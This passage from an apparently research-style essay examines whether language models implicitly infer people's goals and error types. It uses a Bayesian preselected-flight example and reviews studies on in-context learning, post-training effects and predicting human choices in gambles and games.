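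An observer who assumes that everyone deliberates puts "save money" at 0.10 both times, so changing only the preselection tests the hypothesis. It also distinguishes a model of bias from a mere allowance for noise. An observer who thinks that people pick the better flight only 75% of the time is more cautious, but still gives the same answer, 0.25, in both cases. The gap between the two answers therefore matters more than how high either is.

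The example also shows why a predictor would gain from learning behaviour types. Suppose a text describes a second booking by the traveller who took the preselected expensive flight, and this time the site has preselected the cheap one. The full calculation gives a 43% chance that the traveller books the expensive flight again. The observer who assumes deliberation expects 82%, and so will have a higher log loss on average.

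If the site keeps preselecting the expensive flight and the traveller keeps booking it, an observer who allows for default-taking has a posterior probability that levels off at 0.29 for the traveller wanting to save money, because someone who always accepts the default would book that flight whatever they wanted. For an observer who assumes the traveller deliberates, the probability falls to about 0.001 after three bookings.

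When this test is given to a language model, the prompt should state that the site preselects at random. Sites often preselect an option based on a customer's past purchases, which would make the preselection itself evidence about the goal. A model may also have learned to make a stock remark whenever the word "preselected" appears. A version in which the traveller booked by phone and never saw the page can check for this. The preselection could not have influenced that traveller, so the answer should be 0.10 either way.

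*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task by Qiu and colleagues in which an assistant recommends flights to a user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The ideal assistant learns these preferences from the user's choices, but it holds beliefs only about preferences. The task would test whether models allow for habit if it preselected a flight in each round and added users who tend to accept the preselected flight.

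### Knowledge, prediction, inversion and representation

"The model understands human bias" can mean at least four things. In the flight example, they come apart as follows.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model can explain that people tend to keep a preselected option |
| Prediction | It expects 66% of travellers to book the expensive flight if the site preselects it, and 34% if the site preselects the cheap one |
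| Inversion | It puts "save money" at about 0.32 in the first case and 0.15 in the second |
| Representation | It has an internal variable for whether this traveller takes defaults, and changing that variable changes its answer about the goal |

Language models can easily learn about human biases, since textbooks describe hundreds of them. Predicting people's choices also requires knowing when a bias applies and how strongly. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make classic choices in a chat, then asked models to predict them. The GPT-4 family matched people's choices and biases better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 is unlikely to have known less about these biases, which have been in textbooks for decades, so it probably lacked something other than knowledge of them.

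Pilli and Nallur also explain why predicting individual choices accurately is not enough. A model that always predicts the biased choice can be right about most people but misjudge how common that choice is in the group. In the flight example, predicting that everyone takes the preselected expensive flight is right 66% of the time, but it overstates the default's effect by assuming that nobody resists it.

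Predicting behavior accurately does not guarantee that a model can infer the goals behind it, as Shah and colleagues found with learned planners. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that treats the habit as the goal will correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow but will be wrong about what they value.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found a failure of inversion in two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices don't show which currency people like, because the preferred option was always worth more. GPT-4o still concluded every time that people liked Tenits better, and both models then leaned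 towards Tenits in their own choices.

The prompt is partly responsible, since it also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", which strongly suggests the conclusion. People who take the larger sum are also not making a mistake. But the inference has the same structure as the one about the preselected flight. Something other than the preference explains the choice, so the observer should treat the choice as weaker evidence of the preference.

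Inversion without a findable representation is harder to picture. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) has the best example I know of, though it doesn't involve a language model.

*Machine Theory of Mind* describes a small network trained only to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid containing four objects. Each agent had a favourite object, but a fifth of them incurred such a large penalty for every step that they generally went to the nearest one. After watching an agent walk a long way to an object, the network predicted that it would seek out the same object again. After watching an agent take the nearest object, the network gave that choice less weight as evidence of preference and predicted that the agent would take whatever was nearest next time. Inferring intent from irrational behaviour requires the same kind of discounting, although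 an agent that avoids penalised steps is not making an error.

In a later experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that differed in eyesight and memory. They looked for these traits inside the network and at first found no clear structure. After they added a penalty that limited how much information the network could store about each agent, two of its internal dimensions separated the types of agent and two others separated their favourite objects. For blind agents, whose movements revealed nothing about their favourite object, the network kept its prior over the possible favourites. The earlier network may have held the same information mixed together across its dimensions, so failing to find it does not prove it was absent.

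A language model could also pass the preselection test by applying a rule about web pages, such as "preselected options reveal little", without representing the traveller. A second page would help show whether the model tracks the traveller's behaviour type. In the example, a traveller who accepted the preselected expensive flight is a default-taker with probability 0.55, while one who rejected the preselected cheap flight is a default-taker with probability 0.12. If both then keep a preselected insurance policy, a model that tracks behaviour type should treat this as weaker evidence that the first traveller wants insurance than that the second does.

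To establish that a model represents a property, researchers have to look inside the model. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property from the model's internal activations, and then use steering, which changes those activations while the model runs, to see what the property affects. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) shows why both steps are necessary, although it studies what people want rather than how they err. In all six models tested, probes could detect whether someone sharing a finished project wanted recognition or criticism, yet three of the models often offered unwanted feedback. One of the three respected a wish for recognition only 65% of the time, and steering raised this to 98%, so the model had the information but often did not use it. A probe for how people err would also need to be followed by steering.

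### Having a bias is different from modelling it

Many experiments on language models and human bias have the model make a choice itself. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), 3,600 agents built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shopped in a simulated grocery store. Each product was preselected for half of the agents, so if preselection had no effect, agents would choose the preselected product 50% of the time. They chose it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning effort.

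These agents have a default bias, but this does not show whether the same models would recognise one in a traveller. A model could accept every default itself and still recognise that a traveller chose an option because it was the default, or it could ignore defaults and wrongly assume that everyone else does too.

A model might use its own biases to predict other people's, much as some psychologists think that people understand others partly by simulating them with their own minds. This works only if the model and the person have similar biases. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) reports that most of the older models it tested accepted defaults more often than people did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less sensitive to them than people were. A model that almost always accepted defaults, and assumed the traveller did too, would treat the preselected booking as almost no evidence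 and leave "save money" near 0.50, while one that ignored defaults and assumed the same of the traveller would answer 0.10.

Even when a model's choice rates match people's, the causes may differ. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied choices between options whose payoffs are learned from experience. The models' overall choice rates looked human, but they came from a strong tendency to follow the most recent outcomes, which people did not share. Such a model would mispredict a person's choices when recent outcomes differed from the long-run pattern.

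A model can still show a bias after reading a description of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered models coin-flip gambles to measure loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Without background reading, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. The figure was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after it read one that reported almost none. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as mimicry of a bias that the text had labelled as a bias. However, they had told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have answered as the people in the review would. If so, the result is closer to a prediction about people than to a bias of the model's own.

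The wording of a test therefore matters. The answer to "Which flight should this traveller book next?" reflects both what the model infers about the traveller and its own bias toward whatever is preselected. Asking about the traveller's goal, then offering a choice between flights with nothing preselected, separates the two better. The model's own default bias would also tend to produce evidence against the hypothesis, by making the model more likely to infer that the traveller wanted the expensive preselected flight. If the model instead becomes less sure that the traveller wanted it, that bias is an unlikely explanation.

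## Is in-context learning Bayesian inference?

In theory, a network that predicted text perfectly would behave as if it had inferred each writer's goal and behaviour type. Real language models fall short of this, and researchers have tried to measure by how much. Most of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its prompt without any change to its weights. The hidden variable that the model must infer is usually a simple task, such as giving people's nationalities or predicting biased coin flips. In the simplest cases, the experimenter can calculate the correct Bayesian answer and compare the model's with it.

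### A prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) started this line of work with a puzzle about GPT-3. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, even though nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples and such lists look quite unlike ordinary text.

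Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that recognises a biography from its first sentence can predict the second one better, so pretraining rewards inferring what kind of document it is. They call this hidden property a concept, written θ. Mathematically, a concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. To generate each document, they draw one concept from a prior p(θ) and then run the process.

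The examples in a prompt are then evidence about the concept. The model's best prediction is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

This average has the same form as the sum over goals and behaviour types in the definition of an implicit model, but it is taken over concepts instead. If the examples make one concept far more probable than the rest, the average is close to that concept's predictions, and the model seems to have learned the task.

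The proof is difficult mainly because a prompt is not a normal document. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples is improbable and could mislead the inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each example is 10 times as likely under the nationality concept as under a rival, and that a join can favour the rival by a factor of at most 2. Each example then multiplies the odds on the right concept by at least 5, so three examples multiply them by at least 125. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of 20, adding examples might strengthen the wrong conclusion.

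Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, given three main assumptions. The network must have learned the pretraining distribution exactly. The prompt's concept must be among those that produced the training documents. That concept must also be distinguishable from the others, meaning that the information in each example outweighs the error introduced by the joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more text per join. When two concepts are too similar to tell apart, the model may never settle on one, but this does limited harm to its predictions because similar concepts produce similar text.

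To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a set of 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples did not help a transformer trained on documents from only one concept. In-context learning also failed after training on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. As the theory predicts, the transformer needed training documents that differed from each other but were each consistent throughout.

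Other results show that the theory is far from describing real networks. An LSTM and a 12-layer transformer predicted unseen documents about equally well, but the LSTM scored 96% on prompts and the transformer 81%. Models with similar prediction error can therefore differ widely in how well they learn in context. A transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from its training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

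### Evidence for the Bayesian account

The failure on new concepts would be a serious limitation if it were general, because every user is new. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) investigated when networks generalize beyond the tasks they trained on. In one setting, a transformer predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. They compared the transformer with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The "memorizing" predictor assumes the urn was used in training, while the "generalizing" predictor assumes it is a new urn from the same source.

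For example, suppose every training urn held either 20% or 80% red balls. After ten red balls in a row, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.80, because no training urn was redder. A generalizing predictor that starts with all proportions equally likely gives 11/12, or about 0.92.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers behaved like a mixture of the generalizing and memorizing predictors, and that the mixture changed during training. With a moderate number of tasks, a network first generalized and later memorized. They attribute this to a trade-off between the simplicity of the generalizing predictor and the memorizing predictor's better fit to the training data. With more tasks, memorizing becomes more complicated, so the change comes later. A formula with three fitted numbers closely reproduced the networks' predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.97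 in the urn setting. On this account, whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions we attribute to the network. Generalizing is the right answer only if one expects urns beyond those used in training.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) separates two sources of error in in-context predictions. The Bayes gap is the distance between the network and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and more pretraining reduces it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has about the task, and only more examples in the prompt reduce it. When several types of task are possible, the probability of the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example counts, on average, against every wrong type. In the paper's experiments, a small transformer trained on linear and non-linear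 problems needed only a few examples to come close to a predictor that knew the type in advance.

The theory supports less than the title suggests about real language models. The limit on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified transformer that averages its examples and so ignores their order. The gap can also grow when the inputs in a prompt differ from those in pretraining.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six ordinary open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predicting such a string well requires inferring both which process is producing the letters and which hidden state it is in now. The researchers used probes to recover the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the language models' activations, with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is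 a perfect fit. When they replaced this internal estimate with an unrelated one, the language models' predictions became much worse, so the models were using the original estimate.

Understanding people involves a similar pair of inferences, since a traveller's habits are fairly stable while the goal may change from trip to trip. But the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled, and few users supply that much evidence. The predictions were also less accurate than the activations would have allowed. For most processes, the main model did only about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters.

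Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied personas. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 answers in the style of, for example, a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a "persona direction" to its activations. In their account, the examples are evidence for the persona, while steering changes its prior probability. If c is the persona, x the prompt, N the number of examples and m the strength of steering, then

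$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{1 - P(c \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the weight of the evidence, and a sets the effect of steering. The exponent α makes each further example count for less. With invented values of γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a persona with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 (b = −6.9) becomes more likely than not after 48 examples. If steering adds 3 to the log odds, this takes only 16 examples.

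The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model would need before it adopted a persona. The fit supports the Bayesian account without proving it, because other processes that accumulate evidence would produce a similar S-shaped curve. A Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have α = 0 and would need only 7 of them without steering. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and it fails when steering is very strong.

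### Two tests of exact inference

A system's predictions can look Bayesian when plotted and still violate the rules of probability. Suppose a traveller has booked the cheap flight on two of three trips and the direct flight on the other, and nothing about the traveller or the flights changes between trips. An observer who initially considers every booking rate equally likely gives the cheap flight a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.60, on the fourth trip. This calculation uses only the counts, so it doesn't matter whether the direct flight came first or last. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable.

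In the other test, the observer imagines the outcome of trip four before predicting trip five. With probability 0.60 the imagined booking is cheap, and the prediction rises to 4/6, or 0.67. With probability 0.40 it is the direct flight, and the prediction falls to 3/6, or 0.50. The average is 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60, the same as before. This equality is called the martingale property. Imagined bookings contain no new information, so they should not change the forecast on average. An observer who answered 0.70 and 0.55 instead would average 0.64, and would have become more confident because of its own guesses.

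*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the example of a clinical trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the forecast depends on which simulated patient comes first, so does the decision, even though the order is arbitrary.

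They tested models up to GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data, comparing each model's simulated continuations with those of a Bayesian reference.

| Data | What the model saw and simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 values, then 25 simulated | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed in two of three settings |
| Zeros and ones | 50 values, then 100 simulated | Failures were more frequent |
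| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 values, then 50 simulated | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients with a symptom and a disease, in words | 80 patients, then 40 simulated | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models reported, both failed |

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate as data accumulated. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. The researchers concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

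That conclusion holds for exact inference that assumes the observations are exchangeable. A Bayesian who suspected that the traveller's habits were changing could reasonably give recent trips more weight and expect the booking rate to drift. Most text has a meaningful order, so there is some reason for a language model to do the same. A model is also more likely to stop doing the task at some point in a long simulation. If the chance is 1% at each step, it is 39% over 50 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most simulations short and removed outliers, but still found failures.

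### Nearly Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact tests and measure how much worse their predictions are than those of the ideal Bayesian predictor. Their measure is extra log loss in bits, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. After 256 zeros and ones, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. Before scoring the predictions, the researchers mixed in a 1% share of uniform guessing to prevent infinite penalties.

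With so much data, counting symbols gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule, so small samples are better for telling the two apart. After seeing one of four possible symbols, pure counting gives the other three zero probability. The Qwen models kept some probability for unseen symbols, as a Bayesian would. Averaged over orderings, their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of pure counting, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

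Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. The order of examples had almost no effect on small transformers trained without it. When the researchers gave every example the same positions in Qwen2.5-7B, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21. But positional encoding also lets a model use order when it matters. In a task where the first example was the relevant one, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

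How much the order effects worsen predictions also depends on the model and the task. On questions with several pieces of evidence in no particular order, averaging over orderings lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss about ten times as much as Llama-3.1-8B's. An assistant that read a user's past choices in an arbitrary order could therefore misjudge that user even if it were nearly right on average.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied a version of the martingale test to everyday questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The model's own answers contain no new evidence, so its probabilities should not move on average. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Showing the model a few answers it had given independently beforehand reduced the drift,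 as did extra training that pulled its early predictions towards its later ones.

Repeated answering can make a model's answers stable but less accurate. On a test of common sense, answers from the distribution it produced were correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered just once. Accuracy returned to 78% when the process started from five independent answers.

By October 2026, newer models could do much better if they calculated explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on the game of 20 Questions and on ProteinWorld, an invented world in which a scientist identifies proteins from measurements. Without reasoning, the models generally stated probabilities that broke Bayes' rule. With reasoning, modern models computed the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code,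 they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

This removes arithmetic as an obstacle, but it is a different ability from implicit inference. In ProteinWorld, the experimenters define how probable each measurement is for each protein. Engineers lack this kind of forward model for people, which would include probabilities such as how often a hurried traveller accepts a preselected flight. A reasoning model that applies Bayes' rule to a user's choices still has to get these probabilities from its training.

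### From tasks to people

None of these studies uses the way a person errs as the hidden variable. Bigelow's personas come closest, but they concern what the model itself says, and a narcissistic persona does not necessarily make mistakes. The results would carry over only if the training text made inferring behaviour types useful for prediction, as GINC did for concepts.

In GINC, every document kept one concept throughout. The equivalent for people is a text that follows one person through several choices and shows the same habits in each, such as a novel, a diary or a long forum thread, but not a lone product review. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* that pretraining normally treats documents as unrelated even when one person wrote them. They continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts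 placed in the context of the same author's other writing, and its performance on eight tasks improved. Ordinary pretraining thus seems to leave some information about individual authors unused.

The text would also have to contain many kinds of people. A transformer trained on one concept learned nothing from examples, and a network trained mostly on the writing of careful reasoners would improve its predictions little by learning how others go wrong. The editing of books and articles, which Liu and colleagues raise, could matter most here. If text showed only a few kinds of error, a network might model each new person as making one of those errors, much as the memorizing predictor's set of possible urns includes none that is more than 80% red. Errors that nobody writes about would be absent from the training data, as five concepts were from GINC's training documents.

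The hardest condition to meet is distinguishability. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that each example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type of task. But a person's actions often give no evidence against a wrong goal, as when the traveller keeps accepting the same preselected flight. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no number of actions can rule out every wrong goal.

Xie and colleagues showed that confusing two similar concepts does little harm to text prediction, because the concepts lead to similar text. But the confusion matters a great deal for inferring intent, so the training text has to contain something that tells the explanations apart, such as a traveller's remark that "I only took that flight because the box was already ticked."

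### How post-training could shift the prior

Most users talk to post-trained models, and an ability from pretraining might not show in them. Bigelow and colleagues treat personas that RLHF has suppressed as concepts with a low prior. The model rarely adopts them unprompted, but enough examples bring them back. Post-training could affect a model's expectations about users in the same way. Training on conversations in which every request is deliberate and clear would lower the prior for careless or habit-driven users, while training on confused requests would raise it.

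There is little direct evidence on this. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on strings of zeros and ones. But those models also differ in other ways, and how a model predicts digits is weak evidence of what it expects of people.

The preselected flight example can illustrate a shifted prior. Originally, 40% of travellers took defaults. Suppose post-training lowers the model's estimate of that share to 4% and changes nothing else. The table gives the probability that a traveller who has just booked a preselected expensive flight wants to save money. The traveller also accepted the preselected flight on any earlier trips, and it was the cheap one half of the time.

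| Earlier trips | Prior of 40% for taking defaults | Prior of 4% for taking defaults | No such behaviour type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

With no earlier trips, the model with the lowered prior is hard to distinguish from one with no concept of default-taking. After four trips the two differ widely, because accepting opposite defaults is strong evidence of the habit. A test based on a single choice could therefore miss an implicit model of error that post-training had made less probable but not removed. Testing a pretrained model and its post-trained version on the same traveller, with histories of different lengths, would show whether post-training had shifted the prior or erased the behaviour type.

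## Do models predict the choices people really make?

Predictions of behaviour are easier to check than inferences about intent. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no record of someone's actions can establish what they wanted. But psychologists have recorded millions of human choices, many of them mistaken, so researchers can measure how well a language model predicts people's choices without first agreeing on their goals.

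### Choosing between gambles

Liu and colleagues used choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem. They kept the 9,831 problems that stated every probability and gave people feedback. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

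Researchers asked models to predict one person's choice, to predict the share of people who would take each gamble, and to choose as if they were participants. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o did all three tasks, while Claude 3 Opus only predicted individual choices. The models either answered immediately (zero-shot prompting) or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the rank correlations for predictions of one person's choice.

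| Model | With real choices, zero-shot | With real choices, chain-of-thought | With expected value, zero-shot | With expected value, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

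People's choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value. The squared errors that Liu and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o, using chain-of-thought, predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in 97% of problems, whereas most participants took that gamble in only 74% of problems. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.61 with people's choices doesn't show that it predicted them better than expected value would have, because the 0.61 is based on the share of people who took each gamble, while the 0.48 seems to be based only on the majority's choice.

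Part of the gap could come from asking models to predict one person's choice. When most people take the gamble with the higher expected value, the best guess is that any one person will too, so even a perfect forecaster could seem to assume rationality. This cannot explain the quarter of problems in which most people chose the gamble with the lower expected value. Asking models to predict the share of people choosing each gamble also avoids the problem, and GPT-4-Turbo's predicted shares, after reasoning, still correlated 0.85 with expected value and 0.62 with the real shares. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.61.

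Chain-of-thought improved the correlation with people in every model tested with and without it, but made most predictions too extreme. Llama-3-70B's average squared error against the real shares of people choosing each option rose from 0.11 to 0.16. Based on the published figures, answering "50%" to every problem would have given an error of about 0.05, lower than any model's.

The benchmark slightly exaggerates human error. According to the prompts, participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus and paid nothing if they lost. Suppose someone can take $5 for certain or an even chance of winning or losing $20. The certain $5 has the higher expected value, but the gamble pays an average bonus of $1.00 instead of $0.50, so someone who takes it may be calculating correctly.

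### Missing knowledge or too much arithmetic

The models may lack an accurate picture of how people misjudge gambles, or they may have one but fail to use it once they start calculating.

The effect of chain-of-thought suggests that the models calculate expected value rather than draw on what they know about people. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, the correlation between its predictions and expected value rose from 0.28 to 0.94, although its knowledge of people stayed the same. The prompts encouraged this, because all of them described people choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which, taken literally, makes the task an arithmetic problem. This wording is probably not the only cause, since *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains in their own choices even without explicit task instructions.

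Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. With chain-of-thought, these predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with about 0.97 when the prompt described men or women of various ages. But the monkey predictions correlated better with real human choices, at 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55. Adding random errors to the rational answer would have lowered this correlation, so the monkey predictions contained some accurate information about human error that the predictions for people lacked.

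GPT-4-Turbo's zero-shot predictions, made without reasoning, reflected at best a crude model of human error. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these predictions to see which view of people best explained them. Theories in which each extra dollar matters less fitted better than expected value, so GPT-4-Turbo had captured one real feature of human choice. The best-fitting theory was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo usually took probabilities at face value but in a minority of cases ignored them, treating a 1% chance of $100 as an even chance. The same theory also fits people best, but with a curve that distorts probabilities instead of one that ignores them.

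People may make a similar mistake when they predict each other. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really were. Nobody collected human predictions for the choices13k problems, so the experiment can't show whether the models predicted choices less accurately than people would.

### What post-training changes

Post-trained models also predict people less well than their pretrained versions when no written reasoning is involved. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They compared pretrained "base" models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models by measuring how much probability each model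 gave to the participants' actual responses.

The base model predicted people's choices better in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but have grown. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would also fit Pilli and Nallur's finding that the GPT-4 family predicted biased choices better than GPT-5 did.

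Part of the explanation may be that post-trained models vary their answers too little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models reproduced a requested distribution less accurately than their base models did, in all three families tested. In the OLMo-2 family, the error grew with each stage of post-training. A model with this problem might correctly state that 30% of people take a gamble, yet choose the gamble far more or far fewer than 30 times when simulating 100 people. Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often after post-training. Too little variation would not cause this on its own, so post-training also changes which choice a model predicts.

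This is some of the best evidence that pretraining teaches models about how people really behave, but it is limited as evidence that they implicitly model error. A transcript contains a participant's earlier responses, so a base model could do well by continuing that person's pattern without expecting people in general to make any particular mistake. Psych-201 also scores every response, including the correct ones.

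Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, changed the fit by only −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Giving an assistant such details about its user may therefore do little to improve its predictions of what that user will do.

### Training on human choices

If models predict people's choices badly because of how developers train them, training on records of human choices should help. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained a language model on the choices13k dataset. Liu and colleagues report that Binz and Schulz's model predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for that dataset.

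Centaur, published in 2025, applies the idea to much of experimental psychology. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco, 2025) reports that it was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people across 160 tasks, and that it outperformed every specialised model it was compared with. Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on Psych-201 experiments that were new to it and found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the loss they measured from ordinary post-training.

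Centaur also reproduces differences in how people choose. In the two-step task, a person's first choice usually leads to one particular second stage but sometimes to another, and the second stage may give a reward. Some people repeat whatever first choice came before a reward. Others work out whether that choice is likely to lead to the reward again. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes how Centaur's simulated players split between these strategies much as real players do, with some mixing the two.

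Models' predictions are less reliable outside their training data. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test, it made many more errors than people did, by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A model can therefore be less rational than people, as well as more rational.

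Pirolli and colleagues object that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This might not matter for forecasting, but it matters for inferring intent, because a model can predict behaviour well while inferring the wrong goals, as happened in Shah and colleagues' work. Centaur's successes also cannot be credited to pretraining, because its developers gave it human errors as training data.

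### The models of 2026

Newer general-purpose models still predict people imperfectly. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly on records of economic games that people had played online. Claude Opus 5 had the smallest error when given a player's earlier rounds, but its predictions of the next move were still off by an average of 17.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Given only the player's moves in other games, it was off by 25.8 points.

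Nobody could eliminate these errors, because people differ for reasons that aren't in their records. Predictions about groups are easier to judge, since resampling the human data shows how much of the mismatch is due to chance. Even the best model on each task was, on average, 4.6 times as far from the human distribution as chance alone would explain.

Knowing economics did not ensure good predictions. Claude Opus 5 answered 95% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly, and Centaur answered 38%. But Centaur's simulated opening moves were closer to those of real players, with an average distance of 16.9 points compared with 26.7 for Claude Opus 5.

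Across the tasks, Claude Opus 5's predictions varied only 53% as much as people's responses did, compared with 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93% for Centaur. This does not prove that the models underestimate how much people's choices vary, because a forecaster who gives a single best guess for each person will also produce too little variety. If they do underestimate it, they will tend to misread unusual choices, treating a careless one as strong evidence of an unusual goal.

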